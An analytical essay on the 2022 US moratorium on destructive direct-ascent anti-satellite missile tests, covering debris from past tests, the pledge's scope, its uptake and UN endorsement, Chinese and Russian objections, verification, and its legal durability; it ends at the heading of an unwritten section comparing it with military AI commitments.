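# The 2022 US pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests as a model for unilateral AI restraint

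## What the United States promised in April 2022, and why it could afford to

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not destroy satellites in missile tests, and she asked every other country to promise the same. The 2022 pledge, also called the moratorium, is not a treaty and came with no inspectors. About three dozen states have copied it, though not China or Russia, and the UN General Assembly backed the idea that December in Resolution 77/41. The pledge interests people who work on AI governance because one state gave up a military practice on its own, then got others to follow. Whether states could spread promises about military AI in the same way depends a good deal on what the United States gave up in 2022 and how much it lost by doing so.

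### How a missile destroys a satellite

The pledge concerns one kind of weapon, the direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile. *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet by the research group Secure World Foundation, describes how it works. A rocket launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft carries a small "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle finds the target with its own sensors, adjusts its course and rams it. In China's 2007 test, the two collided at about eight kilometres per second, a speed at which no explosive is needed. Most of the kill vehicle's debris falls back to Earth because the vehicle never reaches orbital speed, but many pieces of the satellite, which was already in orbit, stay there.

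Fragments from a destructive test also spread to other altitudes. When Russia hit a satellite at about 470 km in 2021, some flew into orbits reaching 1,440 km, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2022). Drag from the last traces of atmosphere eventually brings debris down, but it weakens with height, so debris made near 250 km mostly falls within months, while debris made above 800 km can circle for decades. The US tracking network follows objects of roughly 10 cm and up, and operators can steer around those if they have warning. But millimetre-sized fragments, which are far too small to track, cause most of the mission-ending damage to robotic spacecraft in low orbits.

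The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* points out that the debris could damage satellites that the attacker's own forces rely on.

### The five satellites

Four countries have destroyed a total of five of their own satellites with these missiles. The figures below for the Indian and Russian tests come from two Secure World Foundation fact sheets, *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) and *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The altitude and debris count for the Chinese test come from the Federation of American Scientists.

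| Test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 1985 (Solwind) | 555 km | 285 | Years |
| China, January 2007 (Fengyun-1C) | 865 km | Over 3,500 | 2,867 still up in October 2016; some will outlast 2035 |
| United States, February 2008 (USA-193) | 240–270 km | 174 | Last piece fell in October 2009 |
| India, March 2019 (Microsat-R) | About 300 km | 130 | Over three years |
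| Russia, November 2021 (Cosmos 1408) | 470 km | Over 1,800 | About 67 left in February 2024 |

In NASA's catalogue of break-ups, *History of On-orbit Satellite Fragmentations, 16th Edition*, Anz-Meador, Opiela and Liou (2022) call the Chinese test the most environmentally damaging event to date. On 10 November 2021, almost fifteen years after the test, the International Space Station had to move to avoid one of the test's fragments.

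Debris falls sooner when the target is in a low orbit, but the benefit is smaller than governments have claimed. Indian officials said all the debris from their test would be down within 45 days, but the collision threw some pieces above 1,000 km, and the last took more than three years to fall. The American strike in 2008 hit a satellite at an even lower altitude, and the US government did not call it a weapons test. The satellite had failed with a full tank of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, and officials said they wanted to destroy the tank before it could reach the ground. Many observers saw the operation as a response to China.

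Russia had probably flown its Nudol missile ten times since 2014 without hitting a satellite. Early on 15 November 2021, five days after the space station had dodged the Chinese fragment, Russia launched a Nudol from Plesetsk, in the north of the country, and struck Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet signals-intelligence satellite of 1,750 kg. The collision created a cloud of wreckage that the station crossed every 93 minutes.

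The seven people aboard the station closed hatches and sheltered in their return capsules, with the American Mark Vande Hei and two Russians in one and four US and European astronauts in the other. SpacePolicyOnline's *VP Harris Pledges No U.S. Destructive ASAT Tests* (2022) reports that the disruption lasted almost a day. Russia's foreign ministry said the debris posed no threat. NASA calculated that the risk of a critical puncture settled at about twice its earlier level. SpaceNews (2022) reported that by the following July the station had received 560 warnings of close approaches by Cosmos 1408 debris, 15 of them serious enough for NASA to start planning a manoeuvre.

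Published counts of this debris vary widely, mostly because people counted different things at different times. The figure of "more than 1,500" dates from shortly after the collision, when US radars could detect that many large fragments. The official catalogue lagged because a fragment is added only after trackers have identified it individually and worked out its orbit. It listed 904 pieces at the end of 2021 and 1,604 by 7 March 2022. By August 2022 the tracked total had risen to 1,783, but debris had been falling out of orbit and only 661 of those pieces remained.

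For tests at very low altitude, however, the catalogue undercounts debris, because fragments can fall out of orbit before anyone lists them. Anz-Meador and colleagues cite the USA 19 test of 1986, which put more than 380 fragments into orbit, of which 18 were catalogued. The modest totals for 2008 and 2019 may therefore be too low.

Forecasts of how long the Russian debris would last varied as well. US Space Command first estimated years and potentially decades, as reported in U.S. European Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*. NASA expected over 90% to fall out of orbit within five years, and in September 2022 a Space Force analyst thought the last pieces would take until about 2033. By February 2024, about 96% had fallen. Solar activity is the likely reason, because an active sun expands the upper atmosphere and increases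 drag on the debris. The analyst had warned that this could upset his forecast.

### What the words cover

The White House's *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing*, the fact sheet for Harris's speech, states the whole promise in one clause, committing the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". Two days later John Hill of the Pentagon and Eric Desautels of the State Department explained the wording at a think-tank event, transcribed in CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*. Hill said the government wanted to limit the deliberate creation of debris in language that other countries could understand without new definitions. It also wanted to preserve its missile defences and its right of self-defence.

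According to Hill, a "destructive" test is one that creates fragments by breaking up a satellite in orbit. The drafters left out the word "debris" because every routine space operation creates some. They left out adjectives such as "harmful" because people could dispute them, and Russia was already arguing that its debris had harmed nobody. Whether a test is destructive is then close to a yes-or-no question of whether a satellite broke up. On that reading, a low-altitude test like India's counts as destructive no matter how soon the pieces fall out of orbit.

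"Direct-ascent" limits the promise to missiles that fly straight up at the target without first entering orbit, so the promise does not cover weapons that attack from orbit. Desautels acknowledged this gap and said that such weapons are harder to define and attribute. The gap matters more now than in 2022. Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States announced in 2025, is to include interceptors in orbit, and the Secure World Foundation (2025) noted that these could also attack satellites. In 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said that the country now has "on-orbit space control weapons". He did not say what they do, according to the Lowy Institute's October 2026 commentary *Golden Dome*.

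The word "testing" leaves the United States the most freedom, because it may still develop, build and deploy direct-ascent missiles. "We're not disarming," Hill said. The pledge also doesn't stop the United States from firing them in a war. McGill University's *Commentary on the US commitment not to conduct direct-ascent anti-satellite testing* notes that the announcement does not renounce use, and that Washington could well claim a right to such a strike in self-defence.

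The pledge still allows test flights that destroy nothing in orbit. Panda and Silverstein (2022) note in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* that the wording permits shots at simulated targets. Militaries have learned a lot from such flights. In the 1960s the United States tested Program 437, a nuclear-armed ASAT missile, about ten times by sending it close enough to old rocket bodies and other debris that a warhead would have destroyed them. Russia's earlier Nudol flights didn't hit any satellites either.

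The pledge covers only tests. If Washington was right that the 2008 shootdown was a safety measure and not a test, the pledge would arguably allow another shootdown on the same grounds.

### Why it cost little

The United States depends on satellites more than its rivals do, both for civilian life and for military operations far from home, so it had more to lose from debris in orbit. Panda and Silverstein say the pledge largely formalised what had been US practice since 2008, and that Washington had stated no intention of fielding a dedicated direct-ascent weapon since the Cold War. The last serious attempt was the missile that hit Solwind, launched from an F-15 fighter. The Air Force planned to deploy 112, but the programme produced fifteen. In 2025 the Secure World Foundation still found no acknowledged programme to build such a weapon, although the 2008 intercept had shown that American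 missile defences could hit a satellite in low orbit.

The tests arguably had little military value. A satellite follows a predictable path, which makes it an easier target than an incoming warhead, so a country can check its equipment through missile-defence trials and simulation. The Federation of American Scientists goes further, arguing that a government unsure of its ability to disrupt enemy satellites would almost certainly not have made the pledge. The Lowy Institute commentary presents military planners' objections that a weapon nobody may ever test destructively is hard to trust, and that a future president might want the option back. Those concerns are real, but they matter less for a country that had already destroyed two satellites.

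The pledge also helped Washington diplomatically. For decades, Desautels said, the only proposal before the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva, had been a Russian and Chinese draft treaty against weapons in space. The United States thought the draft badly flawed but had offered no concrete alternative. The pledge supplied one, three weeks before a new UN working group on space threats was due to meet. The fact sheet named the Russian and Chinese tests but not the American and Indian ones, which suited Washington's diplomatic contest with Russia and China.

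*Ready for lift-off* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2022) reports China's complaint that the United States is not "giving anything up". In strictly military terms, that is nearly right. But the United States did give up the freedom to answer another country's test with one of its own without publicly breaking its word.

### Was it the first?

The White House said that the United States was "the first nation to make such a declaration". This is true of the specific pledge, since no other state is on record as having earlier promised, without conditions, to stop destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles. But the United States was not the first to declare any kind of unilateral restraint on anti-satellite weapons.

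McGill University's commentary cites a 1983 promise by the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons of any type into space. Unlike Harris's unconditional pledge, his moratorium on launching them would last only as long as other states, including the United States, refrained from stationing such weapons there. It also applied to a different kind of weapon. Soviet designers had worked mainly on interceptors that enter orbit before they attack, so Andropov was restricting the kind his own military had spent two decades developing. By that measure, he offered more than Washington did in 2022. The moratorium did not stop the United States from destroying the Solwind satellite in September 1985.

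In 1985, according to the Lowy Institute, Congress barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from them. The next year, President Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. Unlike the 2022 pledge, the ban was law, and it bound Reagan despite his objection. The Air Force flew its missile twice more, in August and September 1986, each time aiming it at a star. The Reagan administration cancelled the programme in 1988 for budgetary, technical and political reasons.

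## How other states joined, and why China and Russia did not

The Biden administration intended from the start for other states to adopt the 2022 pledge. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), the administration's declared aim was to establish a new international norm, a shared expectation about how states should act that can influence their behavior without being law.

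### From one state to thirty-eight

Before Harris announced the commitment, American diplomats showed it to allies and some non-aligned countries, and Desautels said that most of them reacted well. C4ISRNET (2022) also reports his view that support for action against such tests had grown, even in countries that would not criticise Russia in public.

The administration timed the pledge to come before the UN working group met on 9 May. Britain had sponsored the process that led to the group. The Lowy Institute's *Putting a stop to destructive anti-satellite weapons tests* explains that the British initiative focused on irresponsible behaviour because diplomats had struggled for decades to define a "space weapon". A promise not to carry out one kind of test fitted that approach well.

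Canada made the pledge in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Germany and Japan in September, and the United Kingdom and South Korea in October (Arms Control Today, *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). South Korea's ambassador asked other states to "join the relay" (Data Center Dynamics, *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*). Switzerland and Australia followed that autumn. France then joined about a week before the General Assembly voted (Breaking Defense, *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote*, 2022).

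A government could join just by making a public statement. Australia did so while it was building up a military space command.

The Netherlands, Austria and Italy joined in early 2023, bringing the total to thirteen, including the United States. That August, all 27 members of the European Union made the commitment together in a paper for the UN working group, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems*. Five of them had already pledged on their own, so the paper added 22 states, the largest single increase.

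Published totals range from 35 to 38. The states named so far number 35, and Volynskaya's *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms* (2023) catalogued the same number of national declarations. The Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments* (2023) already gave a total of 37 on 20 October 2023. The running tally in the foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023) has the latest dated count, 38 on 5 November 2024. By the foundation's figures, only one more state joined in the year after October 2023.

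### The vote in the General Assembly

The United States submitted its draft resolution on 13 October 2022. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 1 November by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 77/41 on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The UN distributed the text on 12 December, which the Secure World Foundation gives as the adoption date.

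The UN General Assembly's resolution *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all states to make the commitment, which it described as an "urgent, initial measure". It also mentioned later steps that could contribute to binding agreements. Israel voted in favour but dissociated itself from that part, because it prefers norms to treaties in a field where technology changes quickly.

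The nine opponents were Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea did not vote, although six weeks earlier it had signed a statement criticising the pledge.

| What the figure measures | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the resolution among states that voted or abstained | 155 of 173 | 90% |
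| Support for the resolution among all UN members | 155 of 193 | 80% |
| UN members that had made the pledge by November 2024 | 38 of 193 | 20% |
| States that have destroyed a satellite and made the pledge | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The first two rows differ because 20 members did not vote in the UN General Assembly's roll call. The drop to the third row matters more. Governments could vote for the resolution, which called on all states to make the pledge, without committing to it themselves. At least 117 governments voted for it and had still not made the pledge nearly two years later.

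Few of the 38 states that made the pledge gave up anything they could have used. Of the 38, only the United States has destroyed a satellite. *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (Breaking Defense, 2026) lists five others (Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) among the 13 countries that have developed or are developing ways to attack satellites. But that list includes jammers and lasers, so a listed country may not have had a missile programme to give up. The remaining 32 states had no known plan to carry out the kind of test they renounced.

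Michael Listner, a space lawyer who opposes the pledge, stresses this point in Global Security Review's *Two Years After the ASAT Test Ban* (2024). But he also argues that any country with missile defences has a rudimentary anti-satellite capability. If he is right, any joiner with such defences gave up a real option, even if it had no plan to use it.

Promises from states without anti-satellite missiles still have some value. They rule out a test before any ministry has a programme to protect, and they make it more awkward for others to test. Todd Harrison, then at the think tank CSIS, thought the main benefit was that China and Russia would have to justify wanting to keep testing.

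### The Chinese, Russian and Indian objections

China and Russia criticised the pledge as too limited, rather than defending destructive tests. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022), issued that October, they and five other governments called it "a step in the right direction, although insufficient". They objected that it leaves states free to develop, build, test-fly and use the missiles, and does not require them to scrap existing ones. They argued that this would favour states that already have such weapons and discriminate against the rest, chiefly developing countries. They also pointed out that the pledge has no agreed definition of an anti-satellite missile and no verification mechanism.

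The Chinese military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, argued more bluntly that the United States had tested enough to need no more tests and now wanted to "strengthen themselves and weaken others". The South China Morning Post's *China's military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests* also quotes a Chinese military commentator, Hong Yuan, who said that Washington had kept other means of attacking satellites, including weapons in orbit.

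These complaints are partly right. The United States still tests similar interceptors against ballistic missiles. Loverro, an American commenter who supports the pledge, defended it in a reply to Listner by arguing that the US could still test sensors and engagements thoroughly enough to develop a weapon, and that the pledge had "cost us nothing".

But China and Russia have also proven their missiles, so they could stop testing and keep what they had learned. The argument that the pledge is discriminatory applies better to countries that have never tested, but most developing countries voted for the resolution.

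Russia has a further reason to resist limits on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet and Russian planners have treated the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening salvo of a nuclear war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). The pledge would not stop Russia from firing the weapons in wartime, so these plans better explain why it wants to keep them than why it would need further destructive tests. The plans do suggest that Moscow would want a lot in return for any limit, and Washington had offered it nothing. Listner argues that the United States should have bargained, because giving up tests unilaterally invited its rivals to wait for more concessions without making any themselves.

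Some states not aligned with China and Russia shared the objections. Sri Lanka abstained because the resolution dealt only with testing, not with development, production or use, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022). Mexico voted in favour but regretted that the text contained no outright prohibition.

India gave two reasons for abstaining. It regarded debris as a matter for the existing convention on liability for damage caused by space objects. It also wanted a verifiable, legally binding treaty, negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, that would address all threats in space together. Neither reason is a defence of testing, but they allowed India to avoid a promise that would have restricted tests of its own missile.

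### The treaty that China and Russia want instead

China and Russia propose a binding treaty under which states would place no weapons in space and would not use or threaten force against objects there. They see American missile defence as the main danger. In October 2025, China's ambassador blamed the country behind Golden Dome for making an arms race in space "a real threat" (Shen 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*).

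The United States replies that nobody could tell whether a state was keeping such a treaty. Mallory Stewart, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Kimball and Giacomo (2024) in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* that Russia and China had promoted their draft for years without an accepted definition of a weapon in space, and that nobody can check compliance without one. The Lowy Institute's 2026 commentary gives the example of a satellite that can repair another satellite and could therefore also disable it. Australia's delegate also said in the UN debate of October 2022 that it is hard to establish from an object's attributes whether it is a weapon, the United Nations reported.

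China and Russia had made the same two criticisms of the American pledge, that it lacked definitions and verification. Stewart answered that a destructive test is largely verifiable because outsiders can see the missile rise and the debris appear. Other countries can also track the debris afterward, whereas a weapon parked in orbit may look like any other satellite until someone uses it.

Her answer does not address the complaint about fairness, however. Desautels said the Russian and Chinese draft was "specifically designed to constrain the United States", and Beijing and Moscow say much the same about the pledge. The Lowy Institute's commentary concludes that each side offers a binding rule only where it gives up little that it values. The record fits that conclusion, since Washington proposed to end tests it no longer needed, while China and Russia want to ban the orbital interceptors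 that Washington plans to build.

### Russia's own pledge

On 5 October 2004, long before the US pledge, Russia made a unilateral, voluntary promise not to be the first to put weapons in space and asked other states with space programmes to do the same. It then took the idea to the General Assembly, which first endorsed it in December 2014 by 126 votes to 4, with 46 abstentions. The 2022 US pledge took a similar form, with a voluntary declaration, a call for others to join and then a General Assembly resolution. By 30 October 2025, 37 countries had made the No First Placement pledge, almost exactly as many as have joined the American one.

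The American pledge reached 37 states in eighteen months, while Russia's took two decades. A UN resolution backed the American pledge in under eight months, compared with ten years for Russia's. Much of this speed is due to the European Union, whose members are 27 of the 38 states that have made the pledge.

The United States rejects the No First Placement pledge and votes against the resolutions supporting it, partly because a space weapon is hard to define. New Zealand objects that a promise not to be *first* could imply that being second is acceptable. Mexico supports the pledge but insists that it gives no one the right to place weapons in space second. Russia's record also weakens the pledge. The Secure World Foundation notes that the Soviet Union put more than a dozen weapons in orbit between 1963 and 1982, and that Russia may have tested more between 2017 and 2021. Switzerland cited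 recent Russian tests when it abstained in 2022.

### Persuasion or alignment

The First Committee voted on both the American and Russian resolutions on the afternoon of 1 November 2022. It approved the Russian one by 123 votes to 50, with 4 abstentions. All 50 opponents of the Russian resolution voted for the American one, but 96 states voted for both, so most governments did not treat the two as rivals. Indonesia's delegate called such measures stepping stones towards a treaty.

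The American resolution also won votes from countries that do not usually follow Washington. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, all treaty allies of Russia, voted for it in committee and again in December. Uganda abstained in committee but voted in favour in December, while the Central African Republic moved from support to opposition.

A narrower group of states has made the pledge itself. Of the 35 identified above as having made it, 34 voted against Russia's resolution that afternoon and Switzerland abstained, so at most three of the 96 governments that supported both resolutions had made the American pledge by November 2024.

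Alignment may not be the whole explanation. Washington consulted allies early, and some of them depend heavily on satellites, so they may have joined because they thought the pledge was worthwhile. A government with no missile programme may also see little point in pledging not to test one. Still, if states had joined only because they agreed with the pledge, more of those 96 states should have done so. Most likely, the argument about debris won votes from many states, and alliances and the European Union led some of them to make national pledges as well.

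Neither route brought in China, India or Russia. Loverro argues that China and India agree with the moratorium in practice, since neither has destroyed a second satellite. Listner replies that a country that has already shown its weapon works does not need to test it again, so the absence of further tests is not evidence of its view of the norm. Listner's caution seems right, because China and India both declined to endorse the norm in December 2022.

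## Whether the pledge can be checked, and whether it will last

China and Russia are right that the 2022 pledge has no verification system. States exchange no data about their missile tests and have not agreed on how to settle an accusation. But, as the pledge's defenders stress, a state could hardly break it in secret, because other countries' radars would detect the hundreds of pieces of a shattered satellite.

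### What outsiders can see

Mallory Stewart was referring to this visibility when she told Kimball and Giacomo that the commitment is "to a large degree verifiable". John Hill had made a similar point at the CSIS event in April 2022, adding that sensors outside the US government can also track a test from launch to the satellite's destruction. Seeing the launch matters because debris alone is not enough to identify who made it. In an August 2026 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju call the attribution of such tests undisputed.

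Stewart was describing an act that others can observe, but verification usually means more than that. Her account of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows the difference. After Russia suspended its participation, US intelligence still judged that Russia had stayed within the treaty's limits at the end of 2023. But Stewart said the US could not be as confident in such judgements without the treaty's procedures. She also mentioned the monitoring system that states have nearly finished building to detect nuclear explosions. They have built nothing like it for anti-satellite tests, so a government without its own tracking network has to trust a government that has one or buy data from a company.

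Debris from a high-altitude test stays up for years, so anyone with a decent radar can check later whether a test took place. Debris from a very low test comes down sooner, which leaves less time to check, and the official catalogue missed most of the fragments from the American test of 1986. Even then, a satellite that many people were tracking would have disappeared from its orbit. But radar cannot show why a government destroyed a satellite. If a government destroyed a failing satellite and called it a safety measure, as the United States did in 2008, outsiders could confirm the break-up and still disagree about whether it was a test.

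### What stays hidden

Sensors detect a destructive test much better than the ability to carry one out. A missile-defence interceptor and a direct-ascent ASAT missile need the same rocket motors, guidance and control systems, and largely the same engineers and factories. Korda and Raju conclude that a state able to develop one has a latent ability to develop the other.

By their rule of thumb, a missile that can carry a payload a given distance across the Earth can typically lift the same payload straight up to about half that distance. This follows from school physics if we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth. An object that leaves the ground at speed *v* travels furthest at an angle of 45 degrees, covering *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Fired straight up, it climbs to *v*²/2*g*, half as far.

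A missile can lift its kill vehicle to an altitude of about half its range. One with a range of 2,000 km could therefore reach about 1,000 km, high enough to hit any of the five satellites that states have destroyed. The highest of these was China's target in 2007, at 865 km. A missile with a range of 1,000 km would reach about 500 km, enough for the American target of 2008 and the Indian and Russian ones, but not for Solwind or the Chinese satellite. An interceptor with a range of 300 km would climb to only about 150 km, too low to threaten most satellites, so Michael Listner's claim that any country with missile defences has a rudimentary anti-satellite capability applies mainly to countries with longer-range interceptors.

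An attacker must track a satellite's orbit precisely as well as reach its altitude. Hitting a satellite is otherwise easier than intercepting a missile, because the attacker can choose when to strike and rarely faces decoys. Missile defenders must be ready at any moment and may have to distinguish a warhead from decoys such as metallised balloons.

The 2008 satellite shootdown gives some idea of how quickly a country can adapt a missile defense system to hit satellites. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the US Missile Defense Agency had three months to modify its weapon system and three Standard Missile-3 interceptors, and the intercept succeeded. The institute maintains that the mission was not meant to demonstrate an anti-satellite capability, but Brett (2026), in *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*, finds that the United States retains a latent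 capability.

A promise not to *have* such weapons would therefore be very hard to check unless states also accepted limits on missile defence. Korda and Raju think this overlap has held back talks, since governments may see any rule on anti-satellite missiles as a rule on their interceptors. They suggest that states start by giving up destructive tests, which they can do without limiting their missile defences, and perhaps add limits on interceptors later.

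### Whether militaries need the tests

That proposal depends on destructive tests being worth little to the states that would give them up. Korda and Raju argue that a test makes a poor threat because its debris endangers everyone's satellites and cannot put pressure on one adversary alone. They add that a test may alienate partners who rely on space, and that rivals learn little from it because states already know about each other's missile defences from open sources, military parades and recent wars. Korda and Raju also think that missile-defence trials can replace destructive tests.

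The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025) adds that anti-satellite missiles are losing value. Militaries are moving to networks of many small satellites, where destroying one achieves little. Jamming and cyberattacks are also harder to trace than missile strikes and leave no debris. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (Samson and Brett, 2026) found that states were using only non-destructive methods against space systems in active conflicts.

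Russia's record gives some support to the planners' objection, in the Lowy Institute commentary, that an untested weapon is hard to trust. After about ten Nudol flights without a hit, Russia still chose to strike a satellite in 2021. It may have wanted proof that the missile worked, or to send a message.

On balance, Korda and Raju's argument is the more convincing one for states that have already hit a satellite or tested missile defences extensively. It is weaker for a state that has done neither, because that state might learn a good deal from a first hit.

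### Whether a president can drop it

Lawyers disagree about whether Harris's statement legally binds the United States. McGill University's commentary argues that it probably does, citing the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974. Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests, and French leaders then announced publicly that these tests would end. The court held that the announcements bound France, even though no other state had formally accepted them.

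Under that ruling, a public declaration can create a legal obligation if it shows a clear intention to be bound and the speaker has authority to commit the state. The McGill commentary finds both conditions met, because Harris used clear and specific words addressed to the whole world and spoke as vice president and chair of the National Space Council. If the declaration is binding, the United States cannot revoke it "arbitrarily".

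The argument that the pledge is legally binding is weakest on intention, because the way US officials described the pledge suggests they probably did not think it had bound the United States. Two days after the speech, Eric Desautels called it a "voluntary commitment" and described a legally binding agreement as a much longer-term effort. In 2024 Stewart still called the international effort a "political commitment" and hoped that more countries would write it into their domestic law.

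The Lowy Institute commentary takes the opposite view to McGill's, calling the pledge a promise "that any administration can drop". This is hard to dispute as a description of American politics. Even on McGill's reading, a president could cite a reason, such as another country's weapons test, and argue that the withdrawal was not arbitrary.

Other states could eventually make the rule firmer by making similar pledges. Volynskaya concludes that General Assembly resolutions are not binding in themselves, but that repeated national pledges, made publicly and in good faith, could lay the groundwork for binding law. Customary international law develops from what states do and their belief that the law requires it. The refusal of China, India and Russia to join makes this harder.

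Congress could make the pledge binding in US law by passing a statute, but it has barely tried. On 8 December 2022, the day after the UN vote, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the pledge. Both lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Even if they had passed, they would only have expressed each chamber's opinion. The Lowy Institute searched the bills of the next two Congresses and found none that would make the pledge binding.

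The commentary considers why the pledge has not been put into law. If the Pentagon had lobbied against a statute, there should be testimony showing it. The closest the commentary found was a Pentagon official's May 2025 warning to Congress against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards", a general complaint that did not mention making the pledge law. The record is equally consistent with Congress having forgotten about the pledge and with the White House preferring a promise it can abandon.

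Putting the pledge into a statute or treaty would not guarantee that it lasts either. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences and banned interceptors based in space, was binding, and the United States left it in 2002. But leaving a treaty takes a formal, public decision, while a government can let a voluntary pledge lapse by no longer mentioning it.

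### Washington goes quiet

That may be happening. In 2024 the United States was still promoting the pledge, telling the UN's space committee that 38 states had made it. In early 2025 the Secure World Foundation urged the new administration to keep the moratorium, noting that the Pentagon had strongly supported it. But the United States (2025) did not mention the pledge in its October statement on outer space to the General Assembly's First Committee. The statement called for non-binding measures that would not constrain "freedom to operate in outer space", and the pledge could easily have fit that description.

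According to the Lowy Institute, the United States presented seven proposals for responsible behaviour to a UN working group in July 2026, again without mentioning the pledge. Its delegate called the 1967 Outer Space Treaty "essential and sufficient" and dismissed bans on technologies as unworkable. Korda and Raju report that some delegations at that month's talks wanted a ban on destructive tests, possibly a binding one, while others repeated the old objection that a ban on testing alone is too narrow.

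The United States has not publicly withdrawn the pledge, and the Lowy Institute still treated it as standing policy in October 2026. But the US has apparently stopped repeating it. That silence is weak evidence of a change of mind, especially from an administration with little reason to advertise Harris's work. It still matters, because a norm depends partly on governments repeating it.

American policy has also moved towards weapons in orbit outside the Golden Dome programme. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the US Space Force published a planning framework that covered offensive operations. That autumn, only the United States and Israel voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space.

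On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of "on-orbit space control weapons", the first such statement by an American public official, according to Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026). None of this breaks the pledge, which covers only direct-ascent tests.

### The Chinese test of October 2026

In late October 2026 China tested a weapon that the pledge would not have covered even if China had joined it. Three people familiar with the test told Reuters that a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The weapon was fired from orbit, so it was not a direct-ascent missile, and its reported target was not a satellite. US officials still see it as a threat to American satellites, because an interceptor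 built to hit missiles could also be aimed at spacecraft.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, publicly confirmed the test on 5 December. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, quotes him as saying that China launched a surface-to-air missile at the same time to mask what it was doing. This left it unclear whether the ground-launched missile was a target or only a distraction.

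How easily a test can be observed depends heavily on the kind of test. In November 2021, US Space Command announced the debris from Russia's test the same day. The Chinese test became public about a month later, and only because people with inside knowledge talked to reporters. Commercial radar had recorded small changes in the satellite's altitude, and a company had photographed it from about 50 km away, but Reuters still could not establish whether the projectile hit anything. The US military may have known much more from the start, but a norm that relies on international criticism works only if other governments can see the evidence.

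Weapons in orbit are generally hard to identify. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation says in ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026) that outsiders can learn fairly easily which satellites exist and where they are, but not so easily what they can do. States that have joined the UN's registration agreement must report a satellite's general function, but not in detail. Chinese state media described Shiyan-33 as a scientific mission to explore the space environment.

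Korda and Raju had suggested in August that states extend the ban to every test that creates debris, including tests of weapons already in orbit. That would close part of the gap, and outsiders could still check compliance. It would not cover a shot that missed, or one whose fragments all fell straight back to Earth.

Washington showed little sign of wanting new limits. Asked about the Chinese test, President Trump said, "We test weapons in space." Meink, speaking alongside Paparo, said that the United States and its allies had long held back on space weapons to discourage others from building them, and that continuing that restraint would now be irresponsible. He was defending his own programme, so his account of past restraint should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, American restraint on orbital weapons did not persuade China to hold back.

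### Why the quiet since 2021 proves little

No state appears to have destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent missile since Russia did so in November 2021. Korda and Raju list no later case, and China's test in October was of a different kind. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because such tests were already rare. There were five in the 36 years from September 1985 to November 2021, about one every seven years. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 4.6 years between the pledge and early December 2026 would be about 53%. At the higher rate of the period that began with China's test in January 2007, which had four tests in just under fifteen years, the chance would still be about 29%.

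Governments do not schedule weapons tests at random, so these figures are only rough. They suggest that a gap this long would be unremarkable even without Harris's speech. When she gave it, China had gone fifteen years without a destructive test, and the United States had gone fourteen.

The pledge may still have helped. It could have made a test more embarrassing for a country such as India, or helped officials in some defence ministry who were arguing against one. Better evidence would be a case of a government cancelling a planned destructive test because of the norm. No such case has become public, but a government that had cancelled a test would have good reasons to keep it quiet.

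## Whether states could spread military AI commitments the same way

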